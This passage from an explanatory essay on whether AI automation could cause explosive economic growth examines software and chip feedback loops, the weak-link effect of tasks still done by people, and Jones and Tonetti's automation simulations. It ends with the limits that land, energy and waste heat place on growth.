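Halving the returns to software barely changes the threshold for equal automation, but it eliminates the six-year explosion in the software scenario. Lower returns to chips raise the threshold considerably and delay the explosion without preventing it.

The software figure is uncertain. In the studies that Tadepalli compares, the central estimate is 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. All three are above the minimum return of 0.67 that the six-year scenario needs, but the ranges around them reach as low as 0.4.

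The difficulty with chips is how long they take to improve. Ord observes that the feedback loops in AI research take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. A better training method takes months, and a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

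Delays matter a great deal for the 13 percent threshold, because chip research has the largest coefficient of any loop but is also one of the slowest. In the simulation equations, every advance in chip design immediately increases the supply of AI labour. In reality, someone first has to build the equipment, the factory and then the chips. If AI did 15 percent of all tasks, chip research would contribute 0.75 to the loop gain of 1.13, so a delay of several years in that loop would postpone most of the acceleration. Ord expects growth to speed up while the loops get shorter, settle at a fast but constant rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

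### Weak links in the network

The condition also assumes that tasks have an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so that no human task becomes a bottleneck. In the column, Davidson and colleagues describe such bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI. If tasks are gross complements, AI labour matters less as it becomes abundant, and the f in each term of the condition shrinks.

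Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ½, that AI does 20 percent of the tasks in every activity, and that every task starts with the same amount of labour. The loop gain starts at 1.51, and adding 1 percent to AI labour has 20 percent of the effect of adding 1 percent to all labour. Once AI labour has grown tenfold while human labour has stayed the same, it has only 2.4 percent of that effect, and the loop gain has fallen to 0.18. Growth would therefore slow long before output became infinite.

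Full automation of software research is less affected, because no human tasks remain there to limit it. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, the same tenfold increase lowers the loop gain from 1.33 to about 1.03, and the gain then keeps falling towards 1 as the contribution of every other sector disappears. The six-year scenario still holds, but it loses nearly all of its margin and comes to depend on whether the returns to software are slightly above or slightly below 1.

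These calculations hold the share of automated tasks fixed. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite the weak links if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

### Measuring the software loop directly

Because so much depends on software, it would help to measure its feedback without first working out what share of research AI does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its three steps, so one weak step weakens the whole loop.

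They put the return to research at 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

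The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If that figure is accurate, research effort doubled with every 8-point rise in the index, or grew by about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough over this period, though it was getting stronger.

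The 9 percent could be much too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research needs computing power for experiments as well as engineers. If engineers account for a third of research effort, roughly their share of the cost of training a model, quadrupling their productivity raises total effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent a point instead of 9.

But the 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI went from doubtful help to very useful. If the second of the two doublings came with the last four points of the index, the loop was already above the threshold by the end, at least before the correction for experiments. An average over 16 points can't show whether the loop is above the threshold with the newest systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, which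 would narrow the range considerably.

Even a loop above the threshold need not lead to a finite-time explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define "self-sustaining acceleration" as any period in which AI progress speeds up without additional people or computing power, and they think such periods may end when some input runs short.

### Would better software reach the rest of the economy?

In the network model, better software increases the supply of AI labour equally in every activity. Cunningham and colleagues question this because the feedback loop only requires AI to be good at finding better algorithms, whereas the wider economy requires a broad range of abilities. Work in software engineering and mathematics is easy to check automatically, so AI can practise it at scale. Progress in these fields could accelerate for a while without helping much in nursing or construction.

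If that happened, software progress would still drive further software progress but would contribute little to production, chip factories or general research. The extra loop gain of 0.33 in the six-year scenario would mostly vanish, since it comes from AI labour working outside software. But as Cunningham and colleagues also mention, a narrow system that searches for better algorithms might discover one that lets AI learn new tasks from very few examples, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

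Progress could also stall inside software research. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. AI can then at most halve the total computing power needed, however much it improves that process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI exhausts the improvements it is good at finding and progress then stalls until people make the others.

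Better algorithms may also require more computing power before they pay off. Hans Gundlach and colleagues have found that algorithmic progress has so far favoured very large models. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

C = min(A, T)·T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T the computing power used in training. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. A software loop would then stop until somebody built more chips. Researchers may, however, have favoured large models only because they expected ever more computing power. If it stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that work better at the present scale, and nobody knows how many of those there are to find.

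### Efficiency and capability

The network model describes software with one number, so it doesn't separate AI that can do more kinds of research (capability) from AI that does the same research with fewer chips (efficiency). As the previous section explained, Tadepalli models the two separately, with the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed, and finds that progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. To see why neither can replace the other, suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 900 more, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is ½. The table gives the laboratory's research output, measured in researchers.

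| | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips do the work of 900 researchers | 360 | 1,000 |
| Chips do the work of 9,000 researchers | 396 | 5,263 |

Making AI ten times as efficient raises output by only 10 percent when people still have to do half of the tasks. Raising the share of tasks that AI can do from half to 90 percent alone nearly triples output, but raising it further would add nothing, because the laboratory has no more AI labour to spread over the new tasks. Together, the two improvements raise output almost 15-fold.

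To test whether both are happening fast enough, Tadepalli compares them with the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, which is about 0.86 a year in logarithms, or 2.4-fold. Efficiency has been growing at about 0.92, or 2.5-fold, and dividing this by staff growth gives the return of 1.07. Half the weight in the efficiency estimate is on the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance, which fell by a factor of 3.2 a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. At the other extreme, counting only improvements that work equally well in small and large models gives efficiency growth of just 9 percent a year. If that were the right measure, the return would be 0.1 and no explosion could happen with fixed chips.

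Tadepalli measures AI capability by the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR publishes. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI succeeds at half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software and the rest to more computing power. To convert hours into a share of tasks, he looks at how METR's test tasks are distributed by length and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people.

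That 60 percent comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and METR chose its tasks to test AI, not to represent researchers' work. Including every task over an hour would lower it to 30 percent. The capability return would then fall from 3.45 to about 1.4, still above the threshold of 1. It would fall below 1 if research tasks were also much stricter complements than Tadepalli assumes.

Efficiency is therefore both the more likely obstacle and the more important thing to measure. Knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, against 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not a 49 percent probability, since the estimates describe past AI development and come from different periods. In the model, AI that chose research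 directions better than any human would also count only as more efficient at that task.

Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 and the software return of 1 in the network model measure nearly the same thing. With a fixed stock of chips, both values are almost exactly at the threshold for a software explosion. At the central estimate, slowing efficiency progress by about 6 percent would prevent the explosion. If the stock of chips can also grow, preventing it would take a much larger slowdown. In the network model, 5 percent automation of everything outside software adds 0.33 to the loop gain, so growth could still explode with a software return as low as 0.67, provided that weak links don't erode the contribution of the other sectors first.

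## Simulations of gradual automation

When the share of automated tasks is fixed, weak links can stop an explosion that the feedback loops would otherwise produce. But machines keep taking over new tasks, and each takeover removes a weak link. The outcome then depends on whether, and how soon, machines take over the last tasks that people do.

### How fast automation must be

Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite weak links only if each 1 percent rise in AI labour relative to human labour automates at least (1 − θ) percent of the tasks that people still do. Here θ is the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour, which is below 1 when their tasks are complements.

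The formula for income shares in the task model shows why. With AI labour X in place of capital and human labour H, it becomes

human share / AI share = ((1 − f)/f)^(1/θ) · (X/H)^((1−θ)/θ)

Once machines do almost everything, f is close to 1 and hardly changes, so the right-hand side is roughly

[(1 − f)·(X/H)^(1−θ)]^(1/θ)

More AI labour raises this ratio and more automation lowers it. The two effects cancel when 1 − f falls by (1 − θ) percent for every 1 percent rise in X/H. If automation is slower than that, the remaining human tasks take a growing share of income and eventually limit output.

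Suppose people do 10 percent of tasks and AI labour then grows tenfold relative to human labour. Over the same period, the share of tasks people do must fall to 3.2 percent if θ is ½, and to 2 percent if θ is 0.3.

Recent trends in AI make this demanding. If computing power and software kept improving at their recent pace, AI labour would multiply roughly tenfold a year, and at θ = ½ AI would have to take over about two thirds of the remaining tasks every year. If AI labour grew by only 10 percent a year, taking over 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year would be enough.

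### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast American firms have automated since 1950 and how much growth came from it. They wanted to explain total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not explain. TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023.

A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the firm gains only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Suppose a welder and a welding robot both cost $30 per car when the firm switches, and robots improve by 3.6 percent a year more than welders do. If wages and machine prices stay the same, after twenty years the robot costs about half as much per car as the welder would.

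Jones and Tonetti therefore split productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their own tasks, plus any other change that affects all tasks alike. The estimate uses an automation rate of 1.7 percent, meaning that machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the task model, automation raises the effectiveness of labour by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, which is 2.4 percent a year at σ = 0.3. Measured the same way, the effectiveness of labour actually grew by 2.3 percent, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent.

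Improving machines must then account for all of TFP growth. Since capital received 35 percent of income on average, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Official TFP figures already remove the effect of better education, which makes the low figure for people less surprising. Jones and Tonetti argue that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

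These figures are bounds that assume newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. If so, the baseline is at most −0.1 percent and the gap between machines and people is at least 3.6 points. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines.

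They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent, and further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered. TFP growth would have been about 1 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87 percent of total TFP growth.

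| TFP growth lost by freezing automation | Frozen in | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Computers | 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software | 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% |

A loss above 100 percent means productivity would have fallen. Most industries lose less than private business as a whole because their freeze starts 37 years later, so the loss has less time to build up. Agriculture loses little because capital already earns about two thirds of its income.

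The share of growth attributed to automation is zero if one counts only the moment a task switches from labour to machines, and 87 percent if one also counts every later improvement in the newly automated tasks. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the share at around half. The freeze also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with fewer uses for them. Jones and Tonetti concede that inventors would probably have worked on other things, so the 87 percent is an accounting result and doesn't show what would happen if a country banned new automation.

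### Asking ChatGPT about the past

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate the share. For each sector, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle perform. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did at regular intervals, and took a simple average of the fractions. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

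Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and in their January draft they warned that it was the weakest part of their results. One reason for concern is that their published instructions for motor vehicles require every task to have existed in 1950 as well as today, which leaves out kinds of work that appeared later. If people do most of the new work, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the measure overstates how far automation has gone.

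The results are very sensitive to such an error. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's figure, the baseline could be as high as 1.1 percent a year, nearly all of TFP growth, and machines need only have improved 0.1 points faster than people. Jones and Tonetti don't report the effect of the freeze for private business in this case, but multiplying the 0.1-point gap by capital's share gives a minimum loss of about 3 percent instead of 87 percent. Lowering the elasticity σ from 0.3 to 0.1 still leaves a loss of 57 percent. The case that automation was the main source of past growth therefore depends more on the accuracy of ChatGPT's historical estimates than on the elasticity.

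### Three endings

In their simulations of the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that research drives automation. A fixed share of output pays for research, which adds to a single stock of ideas. Each 1 percent increase in the stock makes machines 4.1 percent better at every task and people 0.5 percent better. Machines start out further behind people at some tasks than at others, so they overtake people at one task after another. This raises output, which pays for more research. The difficulty parameter β is 3 and λ is 1, so the returns to research are one third.

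The outcome depends on how good machines can become at the hardest tasks. If they have at least some ability at every task, improvement eventually makes them cheaper than people at all of them, but if they have no ability at some tasks, no amount of improvement will automate those. In an intermediate case, their ability declines towards zero and reaches it only at the hardest task.

| Tasks that people keep | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
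|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| A share that dwindles forever | Settles near 36% | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
| 3% forever | Falls to zero | Slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |

Although these three futures eventually differ greatly, income per person follows almost the same path in all of them for about 75 years. The versions differ only in the last few percent of tasks, which the economy takes a long time to reach. By the ChatGPT measure, people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, people's share would not fall to 3 percent until about 2130. The model reaches that point somewhat sooner because automation speeds up, but until then firms face nearly the same choices in every version.

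Growth figures from the next few decades would therefore not show which long-run outcome an economy was heading for. Direct tests of machines on the hardest tasks would be more informative.

### Two speeds

Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 2 percent and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with steady 2 percent growth.

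In the second case, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones renamed this case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and raised its growth rate to 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, while the slow case barely changed.

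The simulated fast economy already grows by 4.2 percent a year in 2020, about twice the usual American rate, so the intervals between events are more informative than the calendar dates. Income becomes infinite about 40 years after all machines begin to improve like computers.

When the human share of tasks dwindles forever, one number measures the strength of the feedback:

Φ = [h + m × (capital share / labour share)]/β

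A 1 percent increase in ideas improves people by h percent and machines by m percent. The ratio of the shares, about 0.57, measures how much of production benefits from better machines, allowing for the extra capital that higher output pays for. With h = 0.5, m = 4.13 and β = 3, Φ is 0.95. In the fast case, m is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1 and the population grows at the rate n, output per person eventually grows at

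Φn/(1 − Φ)

With n at 1 percent, growth in the slow case therefore approaches 19 percent a year, though it takes centuries to come close. That long-run rate is too sensitive to Φ to use as a forecast. It would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 and 32 percent if Φ were 0.97, and no one can measure the inputs that precisely.

The January draft of Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) used σ = 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40, enough for an explosion after roughly 178 years. The March draft uses σ = 0.3, and the explosion no longer occurs in this case. The two drafts give similar results for the next few decades, with income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend in the January draft and 13 percent in the March draft.

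The automation rate matters just as much. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ is approximately

[0.5% + automation rate/(1 − σ)]/3%

where 3 percent is the initial growth rate of total output. At 1.7 percent and σ = 0.3, this is close to 1. Halving the automation rate cuts it to 0.57, and long-run growth to 1.3 percent, which is slower than today's.

Even in the fast case, weak links cause a long delay. With an ε of 1.06 and initial growth of 4.2 percent, the formula T = 1/(ε·g₀) gives an explosion after a little over 22 years. In the simulation it takes nearly twice as long, because machines must first take over the tasks that people still do.

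Part of the acceleration in the slow case does not come from automation. Jones and Tonetti start the model with a drag of 0.6 percent a year on productivity, which they infer from past data, and let it fade slowly to zero. By 2075 growth has risen by only 0.5 points, so the fading drag could explain much of the rise. Past growth is another reason for caution about the feedback. Jones observes in his essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that many earlier technologies also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments, yet growth stayed near 2 percent.

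### Machines that learn from the work itself

Automation could also advance without any research. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which workers produce data as they perform a task, and the data improve the machines that replace them at it. For example, call centres produce transcripts and law firms produce case files, and AI companies can train systems on both.

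Weak links promote automation in this model. Let D be the data on a task, and let machine productivity at that task be D^η, where a lower η means that returns to data diminish faster. When firms divide capital among the automated tasks, they produce each in proportion to its machine productivity raised to the power σ, so new data arrive in proportion to D^(ησ).

If ησ is below 1, tasks with little data catch up with the rest, and machines eventually do every task. If it is above 1, firms concentrate on tasks that already have plenty of data, and people may keep doing the others forever. Full automation is more likely when tasks are strong complements, because firms can't neglect the scarce ones. Under full automation, wages rise at first and then stagnate, whereas partial automation would let them grow without limit.

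With a fixed capital stock, the end of this process is very slow because the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t and stood at 10 percent in year 50, it would reach 5 percent in year 100 and 2.5 percent in year 200. At Jones and Tonetti's rate of 1.7 percent a year, by contrast, every halving takes about 41 years. Machines could do the remaining work in this economy, but computing power is too expensive to spend on tasks that machines do badly.

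Capital accumulation changes the result completely. Farboodi and colleagues prove that the economy then reaches infinite output in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, data have steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. A simplified version shows how. Once machines do everything, output is Y = D^η·K. Data accumulate in proportion to output, and so does capital once output is large enough for wear not to matter. Capital then stays roughly proportional to data, which gives

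dD/dt = c·D^(1+η)

This is the explosive equation with ε = η, so any positive return to data is enough to make growth explode. Unlike machines, data don't wear out, and every unit of output adds more data.

The explosion may still be far off. If η is 0.1 and data grow by 2 percent a year when the process begins, it comes after 500 years in the simplified equation. Farboodi and colleagues also show that automation can be very uneven before the explosion. Data from one task may help machines do similar tasks, and if chains of these spillovers connect every task to every other, full automation follows whatever the values of σ and η. But a core of closely connected sectors may automate quickly and keep reinforcing its own automation, while the rest of the economy gets so little useful data that people still do most of the work there.

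### Why the forecasts differ so much

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating a little elsewhere produces an explosion within six years. In Jones and Tonetti's, it takes about 40 years even when every machine improves like a computer. The main reasons for the gap are that the six-year simulation has no weak links and starts from the recent pace of AI progress. Different returns to research explain less of it. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, 1 percent more research eventually yields a third of a percent more ideas, which makes machines 3.3 percent better. Davidson and colleagues assume the same increase improves software by 1 percent and chips by 5 percent.

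Coey objects to using several decades of history at all. He was criticising the January draft, in which AI raised output by only 4 percent by 2040. He argues that the last three to five years have brought important new information, and that numbers the model treats as fixed may change with AI. β could fall if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, and λ could rise if it helps them choose what to try.

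In the slow case, the formula for Φ gives a value above 1 if β falls from 3 to 2.8, and 1.43 if β falls to 2. But if growth starts at 2 percent, the explosion is still about 116 years away at β = 2, using T = 1/(ε·g₀). Turning Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast into a fast one would therefore require a higher automation rate as well as a lower β.

Coey also objects that the model has only one kind of idea, so it treats AI that improves AI like any other invention. The March draft, which appeared 18 days after his essay, does not cite the essay. Its new computer-industry case partly addresses the objection by allowing AI to depart from past trends, but all ideas still belong to one stock, and machines still improve at every task at the same rate.

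The research organisation Epoch AI had already built a model that treats AI separately, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025). It links progress in computing power and algorithms to automation, and automation to the wider economy. Users can explore different scenarios on an interactive website. Jones and Tonetti count *GATE* among the works that show explosive growth is theoretically possible, and contrast these with their own attempt to measure automation. The contrast is fair, but their measurements come from a period when AI did very little of the work.

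Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, attributes almost all of its disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. The post expects this by about 2030 and infers that Jones and Tonetti's slow case puts it in the 2040s or later. Assuming the earlier date, it predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fast case. It also reports that a later draft lowers the elasticity σ to 0.2, but argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links.

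The last point is correct within the model, since σ has no effect once machines do every task. The date is much less certain, because it depends on extending the trend in computer-based tasks to physical work. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Conversable Economist adds that organisations and politics may also adapt slowly and could become weak links themselves.

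The two sides also consider very different speeds of automation. The data behind the 1.7 percent figure end in 2023. For AI research alone, Tadepalli's estimates imply that AI takes over between 63 and 92 percent of the remaining work each year, close to or above the two thirds that the speed condition requires at θ = ½. If the whole economy automated at that pace, people's share of tasks would fall from 19 percent to 3 percent in less than two years. At the historical pace, it would take more than a century. But Tadepalli's estimates don't cover nursing or electrical repairs.

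## Natural resources and physical limits

Even if machines could do all human work, they would still need land, metals and energy. Investment can't produce more land, and physical limits cap how much energy it can produce. How much this limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and other inputs. If the elasticity is 1, resources slow growth, but it can usually still explode. If it is below 1, the supply of resources eventually determines how fast output can grow.

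### A resource with a constant share of income

Let N be the amount of a natural resource, such as land, and γ the share of income that its owners receive. If machines do all the work and the elasticity is 1, output is

Y = A·K^(1−γ)·N^γ

This is Solow's model with land in the place of labour. As in Zeira's model, long-run growth is the growth of technology divided by one minus the exponent on capital, which here gives

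growth of output = growth of A / γ

Investment can't produce workers today either, so γ in effect covers both labour and land, which together account for about two thirds of income. Automation removes labour from γ. The table gives long-run growth when technology improves by 1 percent a year.

| Income share of inputs that investment can't produce | 67% (today) | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
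| Long-run growth of output | 1.5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 100% |

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Maya Eden and Kevin Kuruc that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and that this share has not risen appreciably. If the share is 5 percent, full automation would raise growth from 1.5 to 20 percent a year. Land keeps this growth exponential, whereas the same improvement in machines without land would make growth accelerate forever. Trammell and Korinek call the difference a technicality when the land share is small.

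However, the economy would take a long time to reach 20 percent growth. Suppose capital starts at three years of output, the economy saves 25 percent of its income and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Growth is then about 4 percent at first, 10 percent after 80 years and 15 percent after 160.

Without technical progress, growth would eventually stop, but possibly at a very high level. In the earlier example, each unit of capital yielded 0.4 units of output and growth continued at 5 percent forever. If land is added to that economy and receives 5 percent of income, and the economy starts with one unit each of capital and land, capital stops growing at about a million units.

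Limited land can lower wages. When machines are perfect substitutes for workers, adding machines leaves less land for each unit of work, which reduces what that unit earns. If technology improves only the machines, by 1 percent a year, wages eventually fall by 1 percent a year. If it improves people and machines equally, wages stagnate. When machines are imperfect substitutes, wages can still rise. With a land share of 5 percent, they rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 20.

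### Can output still explode?

With research automated as well, the condition for a finite-time explosion, ξ/(1−α) > β, still applies. But α can now rise only to 1 − γ, so the condition becomes

ξ > γβ

When machines did all of production and there was no land, any use of capital in research was enough for an explosion. With a land share of 5 percent (γ = 0.05) and β = 3.1, the research exponent on capital must exceed 0.155. The exponent of 0.1 in the earlier example is then too low, but it is enough if β is 1.67, the lower estimate.

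If research is fully automated, growth can explode even with a much higher resource share. With ξ = 1 and β = 3.1, output explodes unless the resource share exceeds 32 percent, more than six times the present figure.

In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, a fixed input makes even less difference. If it receives 10 percent of income and labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent to make room, a given increase in AI labour adds five sixths as much to output as before. The loop gain with equal automation everywhere then falls from 7.53f to 7.36f, and the threshold rises only from 13 to 14 percent. The change is small because most of the loop gain comes from chip research, which needs no land in this model. Real chips need electricity, so an energy shortage could matter more than it does in the model.

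### A resource that becomes scarce

All of these results hold the resource share constant. If natural resources and machines are gross complements, the share rises as machines become abundant. Let Z be the efficiency with which the economy uses its resource, so that ZN is the effective supply. If both ZN and output start at 1,

resource share = γ·(Y/ZN)^((1−σ)/σ)

where σ is now the elasticity between the resource and everything else. At σ = ½ the share doubles whenever output doubles relative to the effective supply. A share that starts at 5 percent reaches 100 percent once output has risen 20-fold, and output can go no higher until ZN increases.

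From then on, if N is fixed, output grows only as fast as Z. Automated research could improve Z, but each improvement raises output, and therefore the capital available for research, only in proportion. Trammell and Korinek show that even though machines do everything, growth then eventually slows if β exceeds λ, which it does for the economy as a whole.

Growth can still accelerate for a long time first, because the resource share starts so low. With ξ = 1 and β = 3.1, the feedback loop keeps accelerating growth until that share passes 32 percent. The next table shows how much output would have risen by then if the effective supply of the resource stayed the same.

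| Elasticity between the resource and everything else | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when the resource share reaches 10% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| Output when the share reaches 32% and the feedback becomes too weak | 2.2 | 6.5 | 270 |
| Highest possible output | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Doubling the effective supply doubles every figure in the table. The figures still span a very wide range, and the evidence doesn't narrow it much. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often far below 1 over short periods but considerably higher over longer ones. Firms can't run an existing furnace without fuel, but in time they can replace it with one that needs less. Trammell and Korinek infer that the resource share has stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. A low share today is therefore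 weak evidence that the share would stay low if output suddenly grew ten times as fast.

### How much energy is left

Energy isn't yet a fixed input, since a country can build more solar panels and power stations. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) put current world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, about one part in 8,600 of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. More energy would also relieve some other shortages. For example, the rare-earth metals in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout Earth's crust, and how much of them can be mined depends largely on the energy available.

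The trouble is how quickly exponential growth uses up a large margin. If energy use grows at a rate g, the time until it has multiplied by a factor m is

t = ln(m)/g

The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times the energy people use now. If use grows at a steady rate, the time until people need all of that output is roughly the natural logarithm of 19 trillion, about 31, divided by the growth rate. That is about 1,500 years at 2 percent growth and about 150 at 20 percent. Stocks of fuel run out in much the same way. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen usable in fusion, to last 25 billion years at the present rate of use. It would last 1,000 years if use grew by 2 percent a year and about 110 years at 20 percent.

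Heat would become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which Earth enters a runaway greenhouse state, too hot for people to survive, once added heat reaches 10 to 21 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Energy use could grow 600- to 1,300-fold from its current level before reaching that threshold.

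| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat makes Earth uninhabitable | 600–1,300 | 320–360 | 32–36 |
| All the sunlight that Earth intercepts | 8,600 | 450 | 45 |
| All the Sun's output | 19 trillion | 1,500 | 150 |

In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) reach a similar conclusion for slower growth. They expect that at about 1 percent a year, Earth-like planets would lose habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from a star or from fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the heat limit to fuels such as deuterium, since sunlight that reaches Earth already warms it. Abbot and Malani point out that moving industry into space would avoid the problem because the heat would no longer reach Earth's surface.

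Output can also grow faster than energy use. For example, broadcasting a play can entertain millions more people than the theatre can seat. Abbot and Malani found that from 1965 to 2020, world population grew by 1.54 percent a year and output per person by 1.73 percent, while energy use grew by 2.07 percent. Output per unit of energy therefore rose by 1.2 percent a year. If that continued and the population stayed constant, income per person could grow by 1.2 percent a year with no additional energy.

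That would sustain about two thirds of past growth in income per person but contribute very little to an explosion. If output grew by 20 percent a year and energy efficiency still improved by 1.2 percent, energy use would rise by 18.8 percent a year and reach the heat limit in 34 to 38 years. By then, output would be 900 to 2,000 times its present level, compared with the twentyfold rise in American output per person over the past 150 years. Waste heat therefore rules out endless rapid growth on Earth, but it is a weak argument against several decades of it.

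The more distant dates are uncertain. In Abbot and Malani's models, waste heat either constrains growth within a few hundred years or never does, depending on which plausible values are used for population growth and innovation. They also find evidence that people have substituted away from scarcer resources, but it comes from an economy that grew by about 3 percent a year. An economy growing several times as fast would have much less time to adjust.

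### Processes that physical law limits

Automated research might improve energy efficiency much faster than 1.2 percent a year, at least for a while. Some processes, however, have a maximum efficiency that no discovery within known physics can raise. A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, turns heat into work, and Carnot's theorem gives the largest fraction it can convert:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side)/(temperature of the hot side)

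with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the steam is at 873 kelvin (600°C) and the cooling water at 300 kelvin, the maximum is 66 percent. A plant that already converts 45 percent can improve by less than half, however intelligent its designers are.

Solar cells have more room to improve. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts their present efficiency at about 20 percent and the absolute limit at about 70 percent. It also estimates that people waste two thirds of the energy they use. Eliminating that waste would triple the useful energy from the same supply, but an economy whose energy needs grew by 20 percent a year would use up the gain in less than six years. After that, the economy could save energy only by needing less work done, for example by replacing a flight with a video call.

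Aghion and colleagues treat such limits as a form of Baumol's cost disease that can persist even with full automation. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly. If both are essential to production, future growth depends more on power plants than on computers.

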